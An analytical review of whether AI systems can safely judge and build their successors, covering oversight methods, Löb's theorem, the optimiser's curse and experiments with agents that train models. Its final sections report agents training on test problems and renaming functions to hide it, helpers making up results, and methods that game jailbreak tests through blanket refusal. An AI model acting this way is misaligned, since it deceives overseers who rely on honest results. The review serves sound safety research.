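Forecasting is closer to safety assessment, because a forecaster has to give a probability before anyone can observe the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models make the same mistakes, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If two perfect forecasters both give a 70% chance of rain, they will be off by the same amount whether or not it rains.

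Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong judges with weaker ones. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% when only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voted together. An operator who adds weaker judges to avoid shared mistakes may have to accept more mistakes of other kinds. In a safety assessment, she would also have to choose the panel without knowing the right answers.

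### Teaching agents to judge better

If people can't reliably catch the errors, they need agents that rarely make them. More training on human approval won't achieve this, because approval is a poor guide to correctness on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to mark, and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, they might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily mark such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can mark. The agent may then come to understand what makes models lie. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, it may learn only how models behave in those tests. The developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over, because that would require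 marking the designs. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts what carries over or a better way of marking.

Scalable oversight is meant to provide better marking by using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Its methods often break a hard question into easier ones. When two AIs debate a long argument, for instance, a human judge may need to examine only the one step on which they disagree.

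Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in these methods. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, an overseer may still have to decide how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about Agent N+1, and experts may disagree about that. Oversight still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The second and harder problem is combining the answers. In the original form of debate, the parts are steps in a deduction, so if every step is valid the conclusion follows. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and existing methods can't combine them satisfactorily. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which, but they can only draw the connections they know about.

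Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check carefully. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. This would leave fewer pieces to combine. However, the score measures how faithfully the new studies reflect the old ones, so a mistake that runs through the original research could carry over into the new studies.

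### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith also sets scheming aside for much of his argument and treats the difficulty of evaluating research as a serious obstacle, but he thinks people have "a real shot" at overcoming it.

He aims first for an AI that is weaker than a superintelligence but can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He argues that if people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also align this weaker AI, which could then help them with the rest.

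Carlsmith's optimism depends on the difference between empirical and conceptual research. Empirical alignment research resembles physics or biology, in that researchers can test explanations with experiments. In some ways it is easier than those fields, because researchers can look inside an AI and run experiments on it at computer speed. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the long-term future, offers few ways to test a claim beyond thinking and arguing about it, and people have a much weaker record at it. Carlsmith expects AIs to take over empirical research more easily. They could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check conceptual research.

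For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and see whether people using an AI can find flaws that they missed on their own. They could also train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well at difficulty 3, where they can't check its answers.

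Carlsmith also points out that people can judge work partly by what they know about who produced it. An employer who reviews a program may catch accidental bugs but miss ones the programmer has deliberately hidden. If she has good evidence that he hasn't hidden any, her review may be enough. An aligned AI resembles the honest programmer, so its work should be easier to check than a scheming AI's. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reviewers would catch all the accidental bugs.

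The two sides agree on much. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He also accepts that developers can repeat a failed training run but may get no second chance after a failed safety case. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. recommend some of the same kinds of experiment.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much alignment research depends on judgement that people can't check. He thinks an alignment MVP mainly needs a great deal of ordinary empirical science, and he is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues find hard judgement calls within the empirical research too. If they are right, automating the empirical part first would produce many more results that depend on such calls, and people would have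 to combine them all.

They also differ in how much they trust predictions about situations nobody can test. Critics of empirical research object that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. Carlsmith replies that evidence often supports predictions about cases nobody has tried. For example, he can be confident from what he knows about Bob that Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one.

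Carlsmith is right that people can sometimes predict what they haven't tested. But his confidence in Bob also draws on long experience of other people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could take over the world. Agent N+1 will be more capable than any agent people have studied. Carlsmith answers worries about new capabilities by arguing that researchers can study the new AI itself, as long as it doesn't immediately have the option of taking over.

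Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would give agents the records of real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then compare the agents' judgements with the projects' findings. If agents trained on easy questions also judged the hard ones well, that would support Carlsmith's optimism. A safety assessment would still be harder in one respect, because developers have to decide whether to deploy Agent N+1 before anyone knows whether the assessment is correct.

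## Could an aligned AI know that its successor is trustworthy?

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people would catch every mistake in an AI's assessment of its successor. Christiano's older Arbital essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, argues that a well-meaning AI with good judgement could decide for itself whether a successor is worth building. Christiano was replying to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were asking how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and very likely to keep the same goal afterwards. He was not convinced that this problem was especially important for safety. He thought people would probably solve it on the way to human-level AI, or could leave it to such an AI.

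### Judging a successor on its merits

Suppose an agent, A, wants what people want and estimates any quantity as well as they do. A is deciding whether to build a new AI, B, so it estimates how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity. If this estimate isn't predictably too high or too low, A will give B's existence the right weight in its decision. A doesn't need a special theory of trust to do this, just as a shopkeeper doesn't need one to hire an assistant.

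The argument relies on five premises:

- A wants what people want.
- A estimates the value of building B as well as people would.
- Estimates as good as people's are good enough for this task.
- A can rely on its own reasoning, and on B's, without first proving that the reasoning is sound.
- A can afford to wait until it is confident enough.

Christiano's first premise, that A has the same preferences as the people it serves, is stronger than alignment, because an aligned AI may be wrong about what its operator wants. The AI that wrongly thought H liked apples would give a high rating to a successor that delivered them reliably. The premise about estimation could cover this case, since A also has to estimate how much H would like the deliveries. But H knows her own tastes directly, so A would find it hard to estimate them as well as she does.

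The weakest premise is that human-level estimates are good enough. If human experts would wrongly approve one in twenty dangerous successors, an AI that judged as well as they do would approve just as many. Christiano's comparison supports his view of research priorities, because people lose little by leaving a problem to an AI that is as good at it as they are. But it does not show that either people or the AI could do the task safely.

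Christiano also considers whether A might be too careless or too careful. He dismisses the first worry because an AI with calibrated beliefs and the right values would strike the right balance between reliability and speed. He takes the second more seriously, since A might correctly refuse every risky change while less careful competitors move faster and let their systems' values drift. He answers that A could also work on making successors more reliable, and that research done in advance would probably not save it much time. He may be right about the research, but A would still face pressure to hurry.

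### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's researchers focused on whether A could rely on its own reasoning and B's. In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard. Suppose A reasons in a formal theory T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. A wants to build B, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule.

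A cannot approve B by checking all of B's future actions, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2015) calls this the Vingean principle. A therefore has to reason about B in general terms: "B will do only what T proves to be safe, so whatever B does will be safe."

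This reasoning assumes that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. To approve everything B might do, A needs to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every relevant statement φ. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, T can prove this for a given φ only if it already proves φ. So A would have to prove each of B's actions safe separately, which is what it was trying to avoid.

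To prove this, we use a method of Gödel's to construct a sentence C that is equivalent to "if T proves C, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves C. T can also verify that it has done so, and by combining the two it proves φ. T can follow this argument itself, so T proves "if T proves C, then T proves φ".
2. Now suppose that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining this to the previous step, T proves "if T proves C, then φ".
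3. But that is equivalent to C, so T proves C. By the first step, T therefore proves φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves φ, then φ", it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot even prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

An AI can still vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. In a standard example discussed in *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025), Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments. An AI that reasons in Peano arithmetic could therefore be sure that a successor confined to one such fragment would never contradict itself. But the successor would have less mathematics to work with than its builder, and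 its own successor would have even less.

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs to the problem make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can let it put off a task for ever because it always trusts a successor to do it. The problem also affects many standard formal models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own beliefs, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

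Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

Christiano replies that people have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust their judgement to the extent that it has served them well. He thinks an AI should treat its own judgement like the views of wise colleagues, as evidence that new information can overturn. For example, if someone tells you that you give a statement a 49% chance, and also that the statement is true, you start believing it.

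Christiano also responds to the worry that an AI could pass on a defective standard of reasoning for ever. If an AI's designers leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the AI might regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to recover any pattern that helps it make accurate predictions. This is plausible for arithmetic, because mistakes in arithmetic soon lead to false predictions. It is less reassuring for moral reasoning, because an AI could predict events well while reasoning badly about what is fair.

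### From proof to probability

Christiano's reply depends on a theory of how a reasoner can learn to trust itself without paradox. The best-known attempt is logical induction, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A program qualifies as a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

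This condition leads to a form of self-trust, in which a logical inductor treats its future confidence in a statement as a good reason to believe it now. Suppose you ask a logical inductor how likely a statement is, given that it will later assign the statement a probability above 95%. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that, roughly speaking, it will answer at least 95%, even if the probability it currently assigns is low.

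Self-trust in this sense requires more than expecting one's future self to be unbiased on average. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a statement a 50% chance of being true and is certain that its future self will believe the statement if it is false and reject it if it is true. The reasoner expects its future self's probability to be 50% on average, the same as its own, so it sees no bias in either direction. But it would be absurd for the reasoner to defer to a future self that it is certain will be wrong.

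A logical inductor's self-trust has an exception for paradoxical sentences, such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learns that its future self will give the sentence exactly 50%, it can deduce that the sentence is false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50%, it also gives the sentence roughly 50%. The self-trust theorem avoids contradiction because it covers only cases where the inductor has slightly imprecise information about its future beliefs.

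Garrabrant and colleagues compare how an inductor learns to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. This resembles Christiano's idea of trust based on a track record. But Hardy could eventually verify the formulas by proof, while an AI that wants to know how its successor will behave once nobody can stop it has no comparable record to learn from.

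Logical induction removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether A should build B. The self-trust theorem is about a reasoner's own later beliefs, and B may be a different program. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and A may have to decide before they apply. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their inductor uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

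*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) deals with decisions. It defines an agent's properties as ones that "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Christiano and colleagues had already proposed a way for an agent to reason about its own probabilities without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

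Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent follows updateless decision theory, choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. It doesn't need to know what its later self will do, only that it will use the same decision rule, so the result respects the Vingean principle.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also know or overestimate the value of its later choice before it knows what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of unsigned research notes, relaxes this last assumption and finds that an error in the agent's estimate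 carries over to the final result without growing, but doesn't show that such an agent will tile. Demski and colleagues hope to combine their approach with a version of logical induction, but even then they expect the results to be "woefully unrealistic".

Tiling would also preserve mistakes. If A has misunderstood what its operator wants and sees no reason to change, a theorem that A's properties persist implies that the misunderstanding may persist too.

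By 2026, some researchers had stopped aiming for exact guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. According to the paper, the missing ingredient is an accurate internal model of how a system processes information, makes errors and responds to its own modification. An AI with such a model would be better able to judge a modified version of itself, but a well-meaning AI won't necessarily have one.

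### Can an automatic check do better?

Instead of relying on A's judgement, an operator might install an automatic check that approves or rejects each proposed successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no program that always finishes and gives a verdict can approve every real improvement and nothing else.

The proof constructs a candidate that defeats the check. The candidate contains a copy of the check and runs it on itself. It then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Letting the check make random choices doesn't help, as long as it must be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. Keeping the check secret makes such a candidate harder to find, but one would still exist.

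This is a worst-case result, and an aligned AI would not want to construct such a candidate. Moser and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if the check tests a limited number of candidates and gives each a limited time, because a candidate that tried to run the whole check inside itself would run out of time. But the check then guarantees only that an update performs better within the limit.

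An AI could also approve only successors that come with a proof of improvement. If the proof system is sound, this check never approves a bad update, but theorems by Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones, which is the drawback of caution that worried Christiano. These theorems don't apply to a check that consults people, although people may make mistakes too.

### The optimiser's curse

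Even an AI with good evidence and unbiased tests can overrate its successor. It will usually compare several designs and choose the one with the highest score, and a design is more likely to come top if its score happens to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose this way and take the estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

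In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages about 1.54. So if A tests ten equally safe designs, the winning score will on average overstate that design's safety by about one and a half standard deviations of the test error.

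A can correct for this by using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true safety of possible designs is normally distributed around an average μ (mu) with standard deviation τ (tau), and a test adds an error with standard deviation s. A design that scores y then has an expected true safety of

μ + b × (y − μ), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²).

The factor b determines how much of the score to believe. If all ten designs are equally safe, τ and b are both zero, and A should ignore the differences between their scores. If τ and s are both 1 and μ is 0, b is one half. The best of ten scores will then average about 2.2, but the true safety of the design that earned it will average about 1.1. A well-calibrated A would halve the score, which gives the correct estimate on average.

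The need for this correction shows that Christiano's premise requires A's final estimate to be right on average among the designs that A would choose. Unbiased tests, whose errors average out to zero for each design, are not enough. A fully Bayesian A with accurate starting beliefs meets this condition, so the optimiser's curse does not refute Christiano's argument. But people often fail to make the correction, so estimating "as well as we do" does not guarantee that A will meet the condition.

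A also has to know how much to correct. If A in the example overestimates the accuracy of its tests and uses b = 0.8 instead of 0.5, it will expect a safety of about 1.7 when the true value is about 1.1. With a familiar product, past results show how widely quality varies and how noisy the tests are. There is much less of this evidence for a successor more capable than any earlier AI.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and shows that the best correction depends on the aim. In the example with ten designs, halving every score doesn't change their order, so A would choose the same design either way. Leaving the scores uncorrected matters when A decides whether to build anything at all. If the operator requires a safety of at least 1.5, A would accept the design because of its uncorrected score of 2.2, even though its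 expected safety is only 1.1.

The curse can also inflate the results of repeated improvement. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help improve prompts, the instructions given to a language model, over several cycles. The measured improvements compounded to a gain of 29.4%, which the paper calls "optimistically biased" because each cycle promoted a winner chosen from noisy results. The noise was larger than the real variation between candidates, so the correction for this bias was substantial. Prompts are a much easier case than successors because developers can measure a prompt again whenever they like.

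### Ten steps or a billion?

Even a reliable judge may fail somewhere in a long chain of successors. If each of ten successors has an independent 99% chance of being trustworthy, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. One failure may compromise the rest of the chain, because a misaligned successor would then design and assess the next one.

The more steps there are, the less risk an AI can accept at each one. To keep the total risk at 10% over a billion independent steps, it could accept a risk of only about one in ten billion per step. Christiano argues that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading. Ten improvements that each make an AI 30% more productive make it 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13, times as productive. By then its ability to design AI has grown so much that its earlier work is obsolete. He thinks people should worry about tens of changes in the most extreme case.

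An AI could make this many small changes without checking each one separately. Christiano suggests that it collect changes until together they should make it 30% faster, then check and install them as a batch. While it waits, it works at no less than 77% (1/1.3) of the speed it could have reached. This answers the billion-step objection well, but thirty steps that are each 99% reliable would still leave a 26% chance of failure.

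Christiano also points out that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. If a problem at one step would occur at every step, ten steps with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of 1% instead of about 10%. He thinks an unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several different supervisory systems at once, but the AI judges that Hossain and colleagues studied made shared mistakes, which is a reason to doubt this.

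Old versions can also monitor new ones. Christiano expects this to work best when the new version is only slightly more productive, because the old one can then listen to its arguments and evaluate its finished work. If old versions caught nine out of ten failures before any harm was done, the risk per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk over ten steps from about 10% to 1%. The benefit would be much smaller if whatever led the old version to build in a flaw also led it to miss that flaw.

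Christiano thinks the most worrying flaws are also rare. Most bugs make a program work badly, but these would have to subtly change an AI's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. Designers can also choose designs that a small mistake wouldn't make deceptive. These points are persuasive when somebody writes the AI's aims in code, but weaker when the AI learns them in training, because it could learn the wrong aim without any programming error and still behave well in every situation its trainers used.

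### Aligning only the next generation

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives another reason for hope. Its proposal, like the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, relies on small steps between generations. The AIs doing the checking become more capable as their successors become harder to check.

The post imagines AI agents that people can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. People ask these agents to build a new agent that people can trust with 24-month tasks. Many 12-month agents could work together to mark the new agent's work on one 24-month task. They could also test it on hard forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers, which would let them supervise an agent that forecasts better than they do. The new agent then builds the next one.

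Commenters on the post object that it assumes the hardest part, a first AI that people can trust. One notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can check whether it has altered the tests, but they have no such simple way to check its alignment research. According to the post, people need to align only the first agent, which doesn't have to be much smarter than they are. The objection matters less here because this section assumes that the first agent is aligned, but its research would still be hard to check.

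The argument resembles a proof by induction, in which you show that the first case holds and that each case leads to the next. But an AI that is nearly right about what people want may build one that is slightly less right, and small errors can add up. Moser and colleagues give an example in which no AI is trying to cheat. A program can solve all ten of its tasks, but so slowly that it scores zero on a timed test. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one more task but leaves it unable to solve another. Every update passes the test, but after five updates the program can solve only five tasks, although its timed score has risen from zero to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

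Whether a chain of successors improves or deteriorates depends on how much of its error each generation passes on. Suppose each AI inherits c times its predecessor's error about what people want, and adds one new unit of error. If c is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 units. If c is 1, it reaches 10 after ten generations, and if c is 1.2, it reaches about 26.

The post assumes something like the first case. It describes a "basin of instruction following", in which AIs that follow instructions fairly well build AIs that follow them better. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly hopes that alignment will improve across generations. An aligned AI wants its successor to serve the operator well, so it has a reason to reduce any error it discovers. But it has no such reason to remove an error it mistakes for the truth, and its successor may inherit that error in full.

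## What have experiments with AIs that train other AIs found?

Nobody has shown that any current AI system is aligned, so no experiment can yet test how an aligned AI would handle building a successor. Researchers can study how well AI agents train other AIs and how errors get into the results. When an agent in these experiments goes wrong, it isn't always clear whether it knowingly broke a rule, which an aligned agent would not do, or made an honest mistake, which an aligned agent might.

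AI companies already use AIs for this work, but the figures on how much they do come from the companies themselves and don't measure how good the AIs' judgement was. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. (Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant.) Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

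### Removing known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, directly tested whether agents can make another model better behaved. Their agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small open-weight models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), deception, hiding uncertainty, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

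Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. A model was then trained with the method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents shared their results and tried again.

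The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

For example, a training method that raised a model's honesty from 40% to 70% of cases would close half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, in which an AI auditor talks to a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

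For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is inflated by the optimiser's curse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no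 clear difference.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better because good tests already existed for all ten faults. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about undetected errors concerns research that has no such tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to it.

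### What the tests leave out

Chen and colleagues also looked at what happens when the agents have too few tests. They scored one team on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to process. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other tests of the same fault. The negative figure means the model became worse on that test.

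They repeated this on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each scored on a different test. Every team made progress on its own test, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was close to zero. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. An honest agent that knew only its own test could have reported success in each case.

The main experiment had a weakness of this kind too. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But with the number of questions they used, the check could usually detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten of the selected methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise,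 but ten drops in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model is as capable as before.

A check works much better when somebody has anticipated the problem. In two week-long runs, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in larger models. The easiest way to look safer on all ten is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests from the start. In the run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 and would have won without this check, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.61. Of the 73 submissions that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 failed the check on refusals.

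This is why the first danger Chen and colleagues name for automated alignment work is a fault that nobody has a test for. The fault may be new, or it may have been too rare or minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. Without a test, the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to forecast which new faults the next generation will have. That model would learn only from faults that people eventually discovered.

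Their second concern is that progress on alignment might fall behind progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each training run takes half an hour and is scored against fixed tests. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and agents could try far fewer remedies for those.

### Training a stronger model

In most of these experiments, the agent was far more capable than the model it trained. An AI building its successor is usually less capable than the model it trains. In an early attempt to test this case, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a standard index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods.

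Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on the same audit that supplied the final figure. The result shows that a slightly weaker AI can fix faults in a stronger one when an audit can measure them, but not how the stronger model would behave in situations the auditor didn't create.

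Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on the general problem of supervising a stronger model. A small model guesses which of two chat responses people would prefer, and gets many of them wrong. A model eight times its size then has to learn from those guesses. Success is the share of the gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

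where the best possible accuracy is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. Recovering 0.23 of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would bring it to 79.4%. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

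The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on coding. They also tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise, and they suspect that they applied it badly. They had correct answers to compare with, so they could see that it hadn't worked. Developers who use such a method because nobody can supply the correct answers would find it harder to tell.

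### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues studied how agents perform when they have no score to measure their success. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to GPUs. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

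The agents completed all of the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' problem was poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of building the detector, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent would be making a similar mistake, with much worse consequences, if it ran a few tests on its successor,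 saw no scheming and concluded that there was none.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although each had more than half of its credit left at the end.

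Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the papers. If anything, the agents were too quick to drop attractive claims when they found contrary evidence. Helper agents misreported or made up results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a researcher that means well but isn't good enough for the job, although decent conduct on two projects is weak evidence of good motives.

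The failure was also unusually easy to notice, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer looked like. People reading an AI's assessment of its successor will rarely have that advantage.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though that model did find real data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

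### Cheating and honest rule-breaking

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a model unaided. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target tests (such as school mathematics or health advice) and ten hours on a single GPU. It may use any data and any training method, but may not train on the test questions or substitute another model.

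Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching models to format their answers correctly, since the untrained models reached 18.1% when they were shown a few examples first. Agents could beat the developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models specifically for a test of calling software functions, and it scored 89%. Google's own version, which was trained to do many things, scored 67%.

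Newer agents seem to be closing the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, where the official version scores 44.8%. The 36.5% is not directly comparable with the 23.2%, which is an average over all four. Developers may also start to train agents specifically for this job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of practice tasks for them.

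An AI judge flagged 23 cases in which the agents that Rank and colleagues added later used forbidden data or models. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. In one case, Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide where the problems came from. This looks like deliberate cheating, which an aligned agent would not do.

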